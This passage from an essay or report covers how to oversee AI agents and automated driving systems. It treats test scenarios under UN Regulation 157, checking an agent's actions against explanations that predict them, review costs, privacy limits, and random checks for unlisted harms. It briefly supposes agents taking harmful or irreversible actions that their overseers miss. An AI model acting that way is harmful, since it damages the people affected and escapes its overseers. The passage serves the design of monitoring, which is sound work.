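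Rules for automated driving are much more specific about situations. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control, lists a minimum set of tests. In one, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car. In another, the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle. The manufacturer therefore knows the kinds of situation in advance, but the independent body that conducts the tests chooses the exact parameters and records them so that others can repeat the tests.

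These tests assess the car, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to test an explanation of it. If a manufacturer offers an explanation that predicts the car's actions, adding such a test would be fairly simple. The examiner could record the prediction before each run and compare it with what the car does. A fixed list of scenarios would still miss failures specific to one driving system, which only a search directed at that system is likely to find.

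### Costs and disputes

Reviewing an agent's work takes time even when the task is easy. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes about half an hour. If each of the 400 daily checks meant reading a log of that length, the reviews would take about 200 hours a day, or the full working day of 25 people.

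When an explanation predicts specific actions, a program can compare the predictions with what the agent did in all 100,000 decisions, leaving reviewers to check the labels and read the serious mismatches. The budget remains tight when an explanation gives reasons for actions, because a person or another model has to judge whether those reasons are the real causes. Rerunning the agent on edited states also takes computing time, and an agent that may act differently in the same state needs several runs per state.

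Privacy limits what evaluators can keep. An office agent's state may contain private emails, medical details or a client's accounts, and replaying a decision exactly requires the whole context. Removing names and figures protects people, but it may change what the agent does. The AI Act doesn't override data protection law, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* page states that providers' monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. As a compromise, the deployer could run the test on its own premises, under an outside evaluator's instructions, and release only the results for each group. The evaluator would then have to trust the deployer to run the test properly, unless an auditor could inspect a few of the original records.

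People will also disagree about the harm scale. A company may care most about lost payments, while its clients care more about leaked messages. As in the warehouse, the disagreement may not affect the decision. Suppose the first explanation of the office agent matches it in 95% of routine decisions and 60% of irreversible ones, while a second matches it in 90% and 95%. The second makes 4,990 more routine errors a day and 70 fewer irreversible ones, so it scores higher if an irreversible error counts more than about 71 times as much as a routine one. Someone who sets that figure at 100 and someone who sets it at 1,000 would both choose the second explanation. Someone who sets it at 50 would choose the first, and the organisation then needs a rule for who decides. People outside the organisation who would bear the harm should have a say in that rule, since the company and its clients might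 not represent them.

Dangers that nobody has listed are the hardest to cover. The 200 routine checks provide some protection because they are random. If an unlisted kind of harmful action occurs ten times a day, the checks have a 2% chance of including one on any given day and about a 45% chance over 30 days. But reviewers who check only whether the explanation predicted the action may still miss the danger, because an explanation can correctly predict a harmful action. They also have to ask whether the action was acceptable and, if it wasn't, be able to add a new group to the test. Reports from outsiders matter too, since the people an agent harms may notice a danger before its overseers do.
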